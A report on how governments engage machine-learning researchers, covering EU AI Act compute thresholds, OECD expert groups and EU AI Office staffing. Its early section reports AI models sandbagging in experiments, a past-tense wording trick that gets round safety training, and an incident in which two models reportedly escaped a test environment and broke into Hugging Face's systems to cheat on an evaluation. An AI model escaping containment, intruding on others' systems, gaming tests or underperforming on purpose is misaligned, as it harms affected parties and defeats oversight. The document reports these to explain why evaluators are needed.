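# Roles for technical researchers in AI policy: seconded experts, advisory groups and AI safety institutes

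## Why governments need machine-learning researchers and on what terms they engage them

Machine-learning researchers study and build computer systems that learn from data. Most work for companies or universities, but since about 2023 governments have brought in a growing number to test AI models, advise on legislation and explain to ministers what the technology can do. Some become civil servants, while others remain employed by a university or company and work for the government for a few months, or for a few days a year.

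Most of this work concerns general-purpose AI models. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses this term for models that can do many different tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. A frontier model is among the most capable at a given time, so it loses that status as better models appear. Definitions of frontier AI vary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, use the term for particularly capable general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also includes leading specialised models, along with the agents and robots that run on them.

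### What officials cannot do without them

If a company tells a ministry that its new model gives no useful help to someone making a biological weapon, the ministry needs researchers to check the claim. The ministry has less information than the company. Developers know what data they used, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues point out that much of this stays undisclosed. The leading companies also have more capable systems in-house than any they offer the public. Most outsiders cannot repeat the work independently because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

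Finding out what a model can do or how it behaves usually requires an evaluation, which is a structured test. It may also involve red-teaming, which is attacking a system to find its weaknesses, for instance by looking for wording that gets a model to answer a request it normally refuses. Both are easy to do badly. Many standard tests are multiple choice, and a model can pick right answers through shortcuts that have little to do with the skill being tested. In one study reviewed by Bengio and colleagues, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of the more reliable versions. In another study, putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get round safety training. Models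 have also performed below their real ability in experiments, which researchers call sandbagging. An official without technical training has little chance of spotting these problems from a table of scores.

Rules, too, have to fit the way companies build models, and an incident in July 2026 exposed a poor fit in the EU AI Act. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a secure test environment, reached the internet through an unknown flaw in third-party software and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in order to cheat on an evaluation. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported the breach days before the European Commission gained the power to demand documents and model access from developers and to fine them up to 3% of global turnover. But the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so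 it was unclear whether the Act covered the breach, according to a New York Times analysis summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The exemption makes sense for products that do harm only after they are sold, but a model with tools and a route to the internet can do harm while its maker is still testing it.

### The compute threshold, worked through

The AI Act also contains a rule that appears to need no judgement. The Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications, FLOP for short). The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and can significantly affect the EU market. The company behind the model must then evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

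*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, gives several reasons for counting the operations used to train a model. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. A company can estimate the figure before training starts, and outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets. Training compute also tracks cost, so the burden falls on the developers with the most money.

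The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a formula for the estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens, the words or pieces of words in its training text. The 6 comes from the way training works. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

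6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

That is 3.6 times the threshold. The arithmetic is simple, but checking whether the company's inputs are true is harder. The Commission offers a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the chips achieved. With the values from one of the Commission's examples (989 trillion operations a second, half of it achieved), 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations would take about 20 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 84 days. If the company's cloud bills show 40 million chip-hours, someone should ask what the other 20 million were for. There may be an ordinary explanation, such as failed experiments or idle chips. Erben and colleagues recommend that companies report both estimates so that a regulator can compare them.

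The European Commission offers the formula only for "some dense" large language models. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many large models instead use a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through a small part of the network. If the 400-billion-parameter model used only 40 billion parameters per token, training it on the same data would take roughly 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold.

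Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has generated, makes the calculation harder. By the formula, training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on the same 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. But some of those tokens might come from the 400-billion-parameter model, which generated 2 trillion tokens of which the company kept a tenth. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, and the Commission wants discarded samples counted too, so this adds 1.6 × 10²⁴. The total is then 1.06 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. If the company makes the synthetic text public, the compute used to generate it no longer counts, and the total falls back below the threshold. The 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the larger model don't count in either case, because the Commission leaves out the training of a "parent" model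 whose abilities a company distils into a smaller one. It also leaves out evaluations, red-teaming and failed experiments. Because estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, a company that reports 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10²⁵.

The larger difficulty is that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. Developers now get better answers by letting a model compute for longer when it responds, and training compute doesn't include that computation. Bengio and colleagues warn that this may undermine thresholds based on training compute. The Act leaves room for discretion, since a company can contest the classification of its model and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The Commission has told companies that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that typically underlie AI agents. No formula measures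 how autonomous a model is, so someone has to judge it. Harry Law, a researcher who used to work at Google DeepMind, says in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that setting compute thresholds takes people who understand "the ins-and-outs of model training and deployment".

### Setting out options and advocating one

Knowing how training works still does not settle where the threshold should be. Erben and colleagues advise raising it to 10²⁶, which would no longer cover the 400-billion-parameter model in the example. They argue that 10²⁵ catches too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator can properly examine only a limited number. But they also point out that algorithms keep improving, so a given level of ability takes less compute each year, and a regulator who wants to catch every model at that level would have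 to lower the threshold. Whether to raise or lower it depends on what the law is for, and they say science alone cannot easily answer such questions.

*Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the closing chapter of Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007), argues that scientists can choose how they engage with policy, and that their choice affects science as well as politics. The book illustrates four roles they can take, using the example of a visitor who wants to know where to eat. In American Scientist's retelling, the pure scientist explains what a healthy diet contains, and the science arbiter, like a hotel concierge, answers whatever the visitor asks. The issue advocate steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant. The honest broker gives information on all the restaurants and leaves the choice to the visitor. Pielke defines the broker as someone who tries "to expand (or at least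 clarify) the scope of choice" (quoted in *Devaluing Science*, The New Atlantis).

On the compute threshold, an arbiter would tell the Commission how many operations it took to train a given model. A broker would lay out several possible thresholds (10²⁵, 10²⁶, or one that moves with the largest known training run) and list the models each would cover. An advocate would press for 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues did some brokering and some advocacy, and clearly separated their suggestions from the questions they left open. Pielke considers such open advocacy a noble role in a democracy. He objects to the stealth advocate, who presents a political preference as a scientific finding, for example by telling the Commission that the science requires 10²⁶.

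In his later series of the same name, Pielke adds that a single person can hardly be an honest broker, since everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant, and that committees do it better. That seems right, but a committee that draws up a list of options still has some power over which one is chosen, so it matters who sits on it and who employs them. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that Pielke himself accuses the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which is about as large a committee as science has, of stealth advocacy.

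### Four statuses

Governments engage researchers in four main ways. An employee works for the public body under its staff rules and instructions and receives its salary, often on a fixed-term contract. A secondee works for the public body while remaining employed by another organisation. The European Commission, for example, takes seconded national experts, usually from the public administrations of member states. An appointed adviser keeps their main job and sits on an expert group or panel that advises but does not make decisions. Governments also fund outside work, either by paying a contractor a fee for a defined piece of work or by giving a grant for research that the holder has largely designed.

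Some arrangements fall between advising and contracting. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre ran a pool of 15 outside experts who helped the Commission interpret the Act's rules on general-purpose models. They commented on the draft guidelines, as advisers do, but their main product was six studies, including the one on compute thresholds, and this is closer to contractors' work.

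Each status brings its own conflicts of interest. A conflict of interest exists when someone's other jobs, money or personal ties could bias their judgement in a public role, whether or not they do. An employee may own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one next. A secondee returns to an employer who may care how the work turned out. An adviser may earn most of their income from the industry under discussion, and a contractor would like another contract. The usual first remedy is a declaration of interest, in which the person lists the jobs, money and ties that could bias them. Others can then discount the advice or exclude the person from a topic, but the declaration does not remove the ties.

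Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, is the same worry at the scale of a whole institution. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industry acquires regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, although readers now identify him with it. He reasoned that because the state can forbid, compel, tax and subsidise, every industry has a motive to use those powers to its advantage. He overstated his claim, and a fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness and gives the line about industry acquiring regulation as the main example.

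Regulatory capture can happen in AI without anyone behaving badly. If the people who can run a serious evaluation learned how at three or four companies and expect to return there, and most of the evidence comes from those same companies, a regulator may come to share the companies' view of what is risky or reasonable. Barring everyone with industry ties would address this but would also exclude many of the people who know what happens during a training run. Most governments have chosen to manage the ties instead.

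### Five questions

Job titles reveal little about how a government handles this. Five questions reveal more, and they apply to every institution that uses researchers:

1. Who pays the researcher? Unpaid advice is cheap for the government, but it favours people whose employers are happy to cover their time, and companies often are.
2. For how long? A few months may be enough to write a study. Building a set of evaluations and keeping it current takes years, and short contracts send people back to the job market just as they become useful.
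3. What may the researcher see? Erben and colleagues wrote about compute accounting largely without access to it. Of the leading developers of reasoning models they name, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods, so they relied on limited data and informal talks with company employees. A regulator's own staff may be able to demand the documents.
4. What may the researcher publish? Access and publication tend to trade off, because companies show more to people who have promised to keep quiet. The Joint Research Centre published its experts' studies under an open licence, with a notice that the contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.
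5. Who must act on the advice?

The answer to the last question is often disappointing. The Commission credited the expert pool in its guidelines, and after the public consultation it changed the amount of training compute above which it generally treats a model as general-purpose, which is now 10²³ operations. The Commission had set that number itself, whereas the 10²⁵ threshold is in the Act, which provides for updates as the technology develops. The experts' proposal to raise that threshold was not binding. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 EU governments had joined experts in asking for an update and tens of models were about to cross the threshold. The Commission had still not committed to an update.

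## OECD expert groups: unpaid advice by nomination

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris whose members are mostly rich democracies. It compares their policies and writes standards for them. Its standard on AI is a recommendation, so no court can enforce it. Since 2018 the OECD has asked outside experts to help with its AI work as appointed, unpaid advisers.

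### From one group to a network of over 500 people

In May 2018 the OECD's digital policy committee, which consists of government delegates, agreed to form an expert group that would work out what principles for AI should cover. More than 50 people joined, and they met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's final document into a draft and approved that draft in March. Ministers adopted the text that May as the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It contains the OECD AI Principles, which consist of five values for everyone who develops or operates AI systems, such as transparency and accountability, and five recommendations to governments, such as investing in research. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and a month later G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it.

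Only a few of the group's 55 members on the OECD's list were computer scientists, among them Jonathan Frankle of MIT and Nozha Boujemaa of the French research institute Inria. National delegations and the European Commission supplied 33 members, most of them officials. Nine came from business, trade unions, civil society and technical bodies, and the other 13 were invited. The invited members from OpenAI and DeepMind worked on policy and ethics.

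The abbreviation AIGO has referred to two different bodies. It first meant the 2018 group, the "AI Group of experts at the OECD". Since 2022 it has meant the Working Party on AI Governance, an official body whose members, according to the OECD, are mainly the national officials responsible for AI policy. A 2024 printing of the OECD recommendation used the name for both, a page apart. Someone whose CV lists AIGO in 2019 was probably an appointed expert, but someone who joined in 2025 is a delegate.

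The working party grew out of the Network of Experts on AI, a standing network the OECD launched in February 2020, rather than directly out of the 2018 group. The network was divided into groups by topic, and two years later the OECD turned the group on national AI policies into the working party. The remaining groups stayed informal and now pass their work to the governments through the working party.

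In July 2024 the network merged with the expert body of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a separate group of governments launched in 2020. The OECD had hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement that was due to end in December 2023, and talks on a new one failed. According to GPAI's plan for the merger (GPAI, 2024), members could move the secretariat elsewhere or merge with the OECD, and they chose to merge. The merged partnership keeps the GPAI name. It has 46 member countries, plus the European Union, and over 500 experts, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

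According to IndiaAI, GPAI's experts served as individuals for three-year terms before the merger and represented no country or organisation. Under the merger plan, governments nominate the experts, although the secretariat can invite others.

### The terms, from nomination to consensus

Under the OECD's terms of reference for the network, each OECD country may nominate up to two members per group, as may four stakeholder bodies: Business at OECD, the Trade Union Advisory Committee, the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council and the Internet Technical Advisory Committee. The nominating body emails the candidate's qualifications to the Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, which passes them to the group's co-chairs for a decision. Countries and stakeholder bodies can sometimes add observers, who take part in nearly the same way as members but may not get a place when a meeting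 room is too small. The co-chairs and the Secretariat may also invite people whose speciality or background the group lacks, so a researcher can join without being nominated by a country or stakeholder body.

A seat lasts one year, and the co-chairs can renew it any number of times. The Secretariat records attendance and may report it to the nominating body. The seat is usually tied to the expert's job, so experts who change employer must report the change, and the nominating body may then propose a replacement. This is in tension with the rule that experts must exercise their judgement regardless of the interests of whoever they owe their appointment to.

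Each group meets online for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, or roughly six to nine times a year. The OECD puts the minimum commitment at about 2.5 hours a month, including an hour of preparatory calls, which is about 30 hours or four working days a year. Co-chairs give three to five hours a month. The work is unpaid, and the OECD covers travel only in exceptional circumstances, although in-person meetings usually take place in Paris. The OECD expects experts to promote the groups' work on social media while making clear that they do not speak for the organisation.

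The Secretariat records the meetings and may publish summaries that leave out who said what. Experts may use the discussions and documents only for the group's work. An expert with a conflict of interest must tell the Secretariat and the co-chairs at once, and can then sit out the discussion or send a replacement. The co-chairs and Secretariat handle each case as it arises. The terms don't require experts to file a declaration of interest in advance, so the group relies on them to notice and report their own conflicts.

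When a group must agree on a text, the co-chairs aim for full consensus, meaning nobody speaks against the text. They can also accept rough consensus, which the OECD defines as agreement by at least half the participants plus one. In a group of 54, that is 28 people, so a report could go forward as the group's consensus with 26 members opposed. If the group doesn't reach rough consensus, the Secretariat may still use the discussion in a report, provided it describes the disagreement neutrally.

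Under the merger plan, even a report the experts agree on needs approval from the Plenary, where all member governments sit and decide by consensus. The Secretariat first prepares an outline with the relevant experts and takes it to a steering group and then to the Plenary for comments. It then writes the full text in consultation with the experts and brings it back to the Plenary for approval. Co-chairs of expert groups attend as observers, so they can argue for a paper but have no say in the decision. Experts can pursue a project outside the official programme under a separate "affiliated" brand. Governments get three weeks to comment on the proposal, and the project receives no money from the partnership's budget.

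### How a definition travelled into EU law

The strongest evidence of this work's influence is the OECD's one-sentence definition of an AI system. The 2018 group had a subgroup called "What is AI", led by Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, and Javier Juárez Mojica, a commissioner at Mexico's telecommunications regulator. The version ministers adopted in 2019 defined an AI system as a machine-based system that, for a set of human-defined objectives, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

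By 2023 this wording did not clearly fit chatbots. They write essays, which are not obviously predictions or decisions, and much of their behaviour comes from patterns in data instead of objectives that someone wrote down. Under the revised definition, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", its objectives can be explicit or implicit, and its outputs include content. The revision also replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones and allowed for systems that keep changing after release.

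EU legislators were then negotiating the AI Act, whose scope depends on what counts as an AI system. They adopted the OECD's revised wording almost unchanged. The main difference is that the Act's main definition includes autonomy and adaptiveness, which the OECD put in a separate sentence.

The word "infers" matters most here. A payroll program that applies a tax table typed in by its programmers does not infer anything, and the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A program that has learned from past loans how to score new applicants does infer, so it is an AI system under the Act. The Act also lists credit scoring of individuals among its high-risk uses.

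| Date | Body | Step |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 to February 2019 | Informal expert group | Wrote the proposal behind the Principles |
| March 2019 | Digital policy committee (government delegates) | Approved the draft Recommendation, with its first definition |
| May 2019 | OECD Council (ministers) | Adopted it |
| October 2023 | Digital policy committee, in joint session with the working party | Approved the revised definition |
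| November 2023 | OECD Council | Adopted the revision |
| 2024 | European Parliament and Council of the EU | Made a near-identical definition binding law |

The OECD credits the expert group with the first of these steps. In its account of the 2023 revision, it names the committee, the working party and the Council, but no expert group. Some experts may well have commented on the revision. They supplied the starting point for the definition in the AI Act, but government delegates settled the wording that the EU adopted. The experts' ideas could also reach the European Commission directly, because two of its officials were members of the 2018 group.

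### Work in 2025 and 2026

The group on incidents advises governments on how to define, monitor and report harm from AI. An OECD (2024) paper proposed defining an incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly do so. A self-driving car hitting a cyclist is an incident, while one running a red light at an empty crossing is a hazard. Judging by the acknowledgements, the work was divided in the usual way. The named authors wrote the paper, members of the expert group contributed in meetings and in writing, and delegates from at least eight governments gave feedback. In 2025 the OECD added a common framework for reporting incidents, which countries can adapt to their own laws.

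The OECD also runs an online monitor that collects press reports of AI incidents. Its Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, told the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that media-reported incidents and hazards had risen from an average of 92 a month in 2022 to 324 in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*. Some of that rise must reflect journalists' growing interest in AI. The OECD acknowledges in *AI Incidents*, its description of the monitor, that press reports probably cover only a small part of what happens. A failure inside a company appears in the monitor only if somebody tells a reporter.

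The group on AI futures shows more directly what an expert can change. In March 2025 its members met online under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Michael Schönstein, a co-chair who heads general digital policy at the German chancellery, proposed four scenarios for AI in 2035, ranging from a plateau to a transformative advance. The OECD (2025) summary records several objections. Experts thought 2035 was too distant to be the only date, because policymakers needed to know what might happen by 2030. Others doubted that continual learning (a model's ability to keep learning after training) should be one of the three measures of progress, since companies can get a similar effect by updating their models regularly. Some wanted the scenarios to include politics and economics, while others replied that scenarios with too many variables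 would be impossible to compare. They ended up proposing to start with technical capabilities and add politics and economics later.

The resulting paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026. It sets out four scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The end date had moved from 2035 to 2030, as the experts had urged. One cannot prove that the meeting caused the change, but advice of this kind rarely leaves clearer evidence of influence. According to the OECD, the paper also contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026.

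At the same meeting the group discussed agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue goals over long periods with little supervision. One expert questioned whether "agentic AI" was a coherent category. The topic later got its own expert group, and the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) compares existing definitions with the OECD's definition of an AI system. The OECD's summary post, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its surroundings with some autonomy, and agentic AI as generally meaning several coordinated agents that divide up a complex task. PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* reports that, before publication, the 2026 paper went through a GPAI Plenary in November 2025 and a workshop of over 190 experts, and that 16 national delegations gave input. This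 was extensive consultation for a paper about terminology, but the history of the 2019 definition suggests that terminology can matter a great deal.

The scenarios rely on the AI Capability Indicators, which a different part of the OECD, the Centre for Educational Research and Innovation, developed with over 50 outside computer scientists and psychologists. A trial version, released in June 2025, rates AI on nine abilities, including social interaction, creativity and robot intelligence, using five-level scales that end at full human equivalence. One aim is to let governments check technology companies' claims about their systems. The team also drafted an indicator for consciousness but left it out of the release.

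In 2026 the OECD compared the indicators with what different jobs require. Office and administrative support was the closest match to current AI, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. Ratings like these go out of date quickly, and the project made keeping them current one of its two priorities for the year.

At the time of the merger there were ten groups. The OECD's six covered:

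- data and privacy
- the AI Index, which measures how far countries have put the Recommendation into practice
- risk and accountability
- AI futures
- incidents
- compute and climate

GPAI brought in four more groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Groups on health and agentic AI have since joined them. The OECD's site still has pages or tools on all ten of the original subjects, with "compute and climate" shortened to "compute", but it presents them as themes, which does not prove that the groups still meet.

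### What a seat is worth

Thirty hours a year is a small commitment for access to this many governments. Officials sit in the groups, so an expert who objected to the 2035 date could say so directly to the German chancellery's head of digital policy, whom few researchers could arrange to meet on their own.

Researchers in these groups have no control over the result. The groups are not official OECD bodies and cannot issue guidance in the OECD's name. A single government can hold up a paper because the Plenary works by consensus. The EU's scientific panel on AI, by contrast, pays its experts for certain tasks and can formally warn a regulator about a dangerous model. The OECD's published summaries generally don't attribute comments to individuals, so an academic may find it hard to show a funder what their advice achieved.

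Unpaid seats also favour people who already have a salary from somewhere else. The OECD (2023) list of attendees at the futures group's first meeting includes 50 people besides four OECD staff. Seven of them, about a seventh, worked for large technology companies or AI developers: Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, DeepMind, IBM, Intel and Sony. Most of the others had posts at universities, think tanks, foundations or ministries, and only one was listed as independent. Companies did not dominate the meeting, but it lacked people whom nobody pays to attend, and most of those present were senior. A doctoral student who had spent the previous year testing models might have had more to say about them than some of the directors who attended.

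Companies do have other ways to take part. Business at OECD holds online meetings on digital policy twice a month and sends its members to OECD sessions at every level down to the expert groups. At the March 2025 meeting, the session on agentic AI began with a demonstration by Anthropic's head of product public policy, who showed the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet analysing legislation and drafting emails for congressional staff, and described Anthropic as a safety-focused company. Francesca Rossi of IBM, another co-chair, then presented the plan for the work on agents. Rossi spent a good part of the talk on risks such as bias and over-reliance, and participants raised concerns about errors that build up over many steps, so this was not a sales event. Still, officials who first see a technology in a vendor's demonstration may well go on thinking about it in the vendor's terms.

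The case for broad membership is that a mixed group has both the companies' knowledge and people who can challenge what the companies say. The first futures meeting included the digital-rights organisation Access Now and the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of the industry. Members argued that the range of backgrounds was essential to seeing the effects of AI as a whole. They also asked the OECD to record disagreements instead of pressing everyone into a moderate consensus, and its summary does report splits over open-source models and over how much attention to give artificial general intelligence. Broad membership seems a good answer to the worry about company influence, since the groups only advise and the industry's critics have seats too, but it doesn't help people who can't afford to attend. A modest fee for experts without an institutional salary would help them more than barring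 companies would.

Some members of the futures group also worried that the OECD would set the standards and developing countries would have to follow them. The merger partly addressed this, because Brazil, India and Senegal now have the same standing as the United States in GPAI's decisions. But a country that wants to join has to show that it can nominate experts who know enough about AI, and those experts will also need employers willing to give them the time.

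## Technical staff and seconded national experts at the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It belongs to DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, and also promotes the use of AI in Europe. Its technology specialists work full time and, since 2 August 2026, can help to make AI companies hand over documents, whereas an OECD expert gives about four days a year and has no power over anyone. When the Commission announced the office's structure in May 2024, Euronews (2024) reported that the office would employ 140 people and that the Commission still had to recruit about 80 of them.

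### Two ways in

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12.11.2008 laying down rules on the secondment* (2008) still sets the terms for national experts seconded to the AI Office. Most of the office's technology specialists are contract agents, whom the Commission employs directly for a fixed term. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a July 2026 call for candidates, gives their current terms.

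| | Seconded national expert | Contract agent |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | A public administration or intergovernmental organisation; by exception a university, research institute or other public body | The European Commission |
| Pay | Salary from the home employer, usually with allowances from the Commission | Salary from the Commission |
| Length | Six months to two years at first, normally four years at most, exceptionally six | One year at first, six years at most |
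| Languages | Two EU languages | Two EU languages |
| How to apply | Through the home country's mission to the EU | Directly, after registering in the EU's selection database |
| Standard test | None | Multiple choice, on a computer |

### Staff on loan

In May 2024, Charalambous (2024), a head of unit in the Commission's personnel department, wrote to the member states' ambassadors asking for 20 national experts for the new office. Six posts were for technology specialists, seven for legal officers and seven for policy specialists. Each post lasted a year, could be extended and came with allowances. The policy posts could also involve technical work. The European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2024) for these posts mentions investigating possible infringements, requesting documents and conducting evaluations.

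The Commission restricts who can lend staff to keep private interests from compromising its independence. A researcher at an AI company therefore can't normally come on loan. A university researcher can if the university doesn't distribute profits and the Commission's head of personnel approves the individual case. The commissioner in charge of personnel may waive these conditions in exceptional cases, so company staff could still be accepted, but the commissioner must report regularly on these waivers. Every candidate needs at least three years of relevant experience and must have worked for the lending employer for at least the last 12 months.

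The home employer must keep paying a seconded expert's salary at its previous level, along with social security and pension contributions. This is easy enough for a ministry that wants someone in Brussels. But a university would be paying for up to four years of work that it doesn't get, and a researcher whose salary comes from a project grant would also have to persuade the funder to agree.

The Commission's allowances cover living costs. In 2008 the daily rate in Brussels was €119.39, payable on weekends and holidays too, plus a monthly sum that depended on how far away the expert had been working. Someone from 1,000 km away received an extra €358.14, so a 30-day month came to:

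30 × €119.39 + €358.14 = €3,939.84

These rates rise automatically with EU officials' pay, so today's are higher. The allowances come on top of a full salary from home and can make a secondment quite comfortable, especially for someone from a country where public salaries are low. The Commission also takes "cost-free" experts, who get no allowances, which gives an advantage to governments that can afford to top up their experts' pay.

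Secondees assist the Commission's own staff. They may not manage a team, even while their boss is away, and they may not negotiate for the Commission on their own. Only the Commission can approve the results of their work and sign the resulting documents. A seconded researcher could design a test of a model's hacking ability, run it and write up the findings, but an official would have to adopt the findings before they had any formal standing.

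Secondees can publish work about the EU's activities if they first tell their head of unit, who has 30 working days to object in writing and must be able to show that the text could seriously harm the EU's legitimate interests. If no objection arrives, the secondee can publish. However, the EU owns the rights to anything secondees produce on duty, and they need authorisation to disclose non-public information they received there. A paper on how to measure deception in language models would probably be allowed, but one with results from a company's unreleased model would need the agreement of both the company and the Commission.

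### Staff on contract

The July 2026 call covers about 40 technical and non-technical posts over the whole of 2027. The Commission wants technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, but has not fixed how many of each. It has reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment, depending on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget from 2028.

The technical profile is broad. The European Commission lists ten specialisms, and people who have trained large language models are only one group. Others include:

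- safety researchers who do red-teaming or interpretability (working out what happens inside a model)
- security specialists who know how to stop someone stealing a model's weights (its trained parameters)
- social scientists who run experiments and surveys on the effects of AI
- experts on the chips and data centres behind AI
- forecasters who study where capabilities are heading
- specialists in one area of risk, such as chemical and biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system

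Once hired, they may build benchmarks and run evaluations, follow the market, and investigate suspected infringements in teams with lawyers.

Candidates fill in a form and separately register with the EU's personnel selection office. When a post opens, the Commission searches its database for the best-matching candidates and may invite them to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Passing doesn't guarantee a job. The form was due on 8 September 2026 and the jobs are for 2027, so a successful candidate might start four to almost 16 months after applying.

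This is the normal route for someone with industry experience. The Commission won't usually take an engineer on secondment from Google, presumably because the engineer would still have a tie to the company. But it can hire one who has left, and Transformer names Simon Möller as a recruit from Google. Former employees may still have ties such as shares, which the call covers in one sentence that makes the post subject to rules on conflicts of interest and leaves the detail to the general staff rules. Secondees and their employers, by contrast, must confirm in writing before the secondment starts that they know of no conflict with the intended duties.

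### How many people work there

Published figures for the AI Office's staff range from 36 to over 140. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 people, including recruits from two hiring rounds in 2024 that brought in 27 technology specialists. According to Transformer, it planned to add another 35 by the end of 2025, for a total of about 160. But in June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had over 140 staff, with over 40 in the AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that most people in that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Either the office hired far fewer people than planned or almost as many people left as joined.

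In July 2026 Stan reported that the unit about to receive the new enforcement powers had 36 people. The larger totals cover the whole office. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units, including ones for robotics, health and "AI for Societal Good" whose main work is not testing frontier models. An opinion piece in European Business Review complained that a headline total therefore makes the enforcement effort look larger than it is. The gap between Virkkunen's "over 40" and Stan's 36 is small, and could come from a few departures or from leaving out support staff.

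On 31 July, two days before the powers began, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. That figure may include existing staff, because it is close to the size of the existing safety unit, and in September eight think tanks still used a figure of 36 when they asked the Commission for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). If all 38 were new, the office would have about 180 staff. The evidence best fits an office of at least 140 people, about 40 of whom work mainly on the safety of general-purpose models. Lawyers in the regulation and compliance unit also work on enforcement, so more people may be involved in a given case.

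Forty people is a small number. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units needed at least 200 people between them. There is no formula for the right size of an AI regulator, and politicians and think tanks that care about a law tend to want more people to enforce it. But the Commission plans to hire about 40 more people for these two units in a single year, which suggests that it also considers the current number too low.

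### Two senior posts that stayed empty

When the office opened in June 2024, it lacked a head for the AI safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reported that the Commission did not expect to announce either appointment before that summer, but both posts took far longer to fill.

The Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse head of the AI Office's safety unit in December 2025. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) says he has two decades of experience in digital policy. The Commission thus chose someone who knows the institutions and left the science to the people under him. This may well be the right choice for a unit whose findings have to become legal decisions, but it made the scientific adviser more important.

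The Commission first looked for the AI Office's lead scientific adviser among its own staff and those of other EU institutions. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel argued that it would struggle to find a qualified internal candidate and that good researchers would be less willing to join an office without a respected scientist in charge. The Commission did fail to find a suitable internal candidate and opened the post to outsiders, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up*. The new deadline passed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following May, although dozens of people had applied, Euronews (2025) reported.

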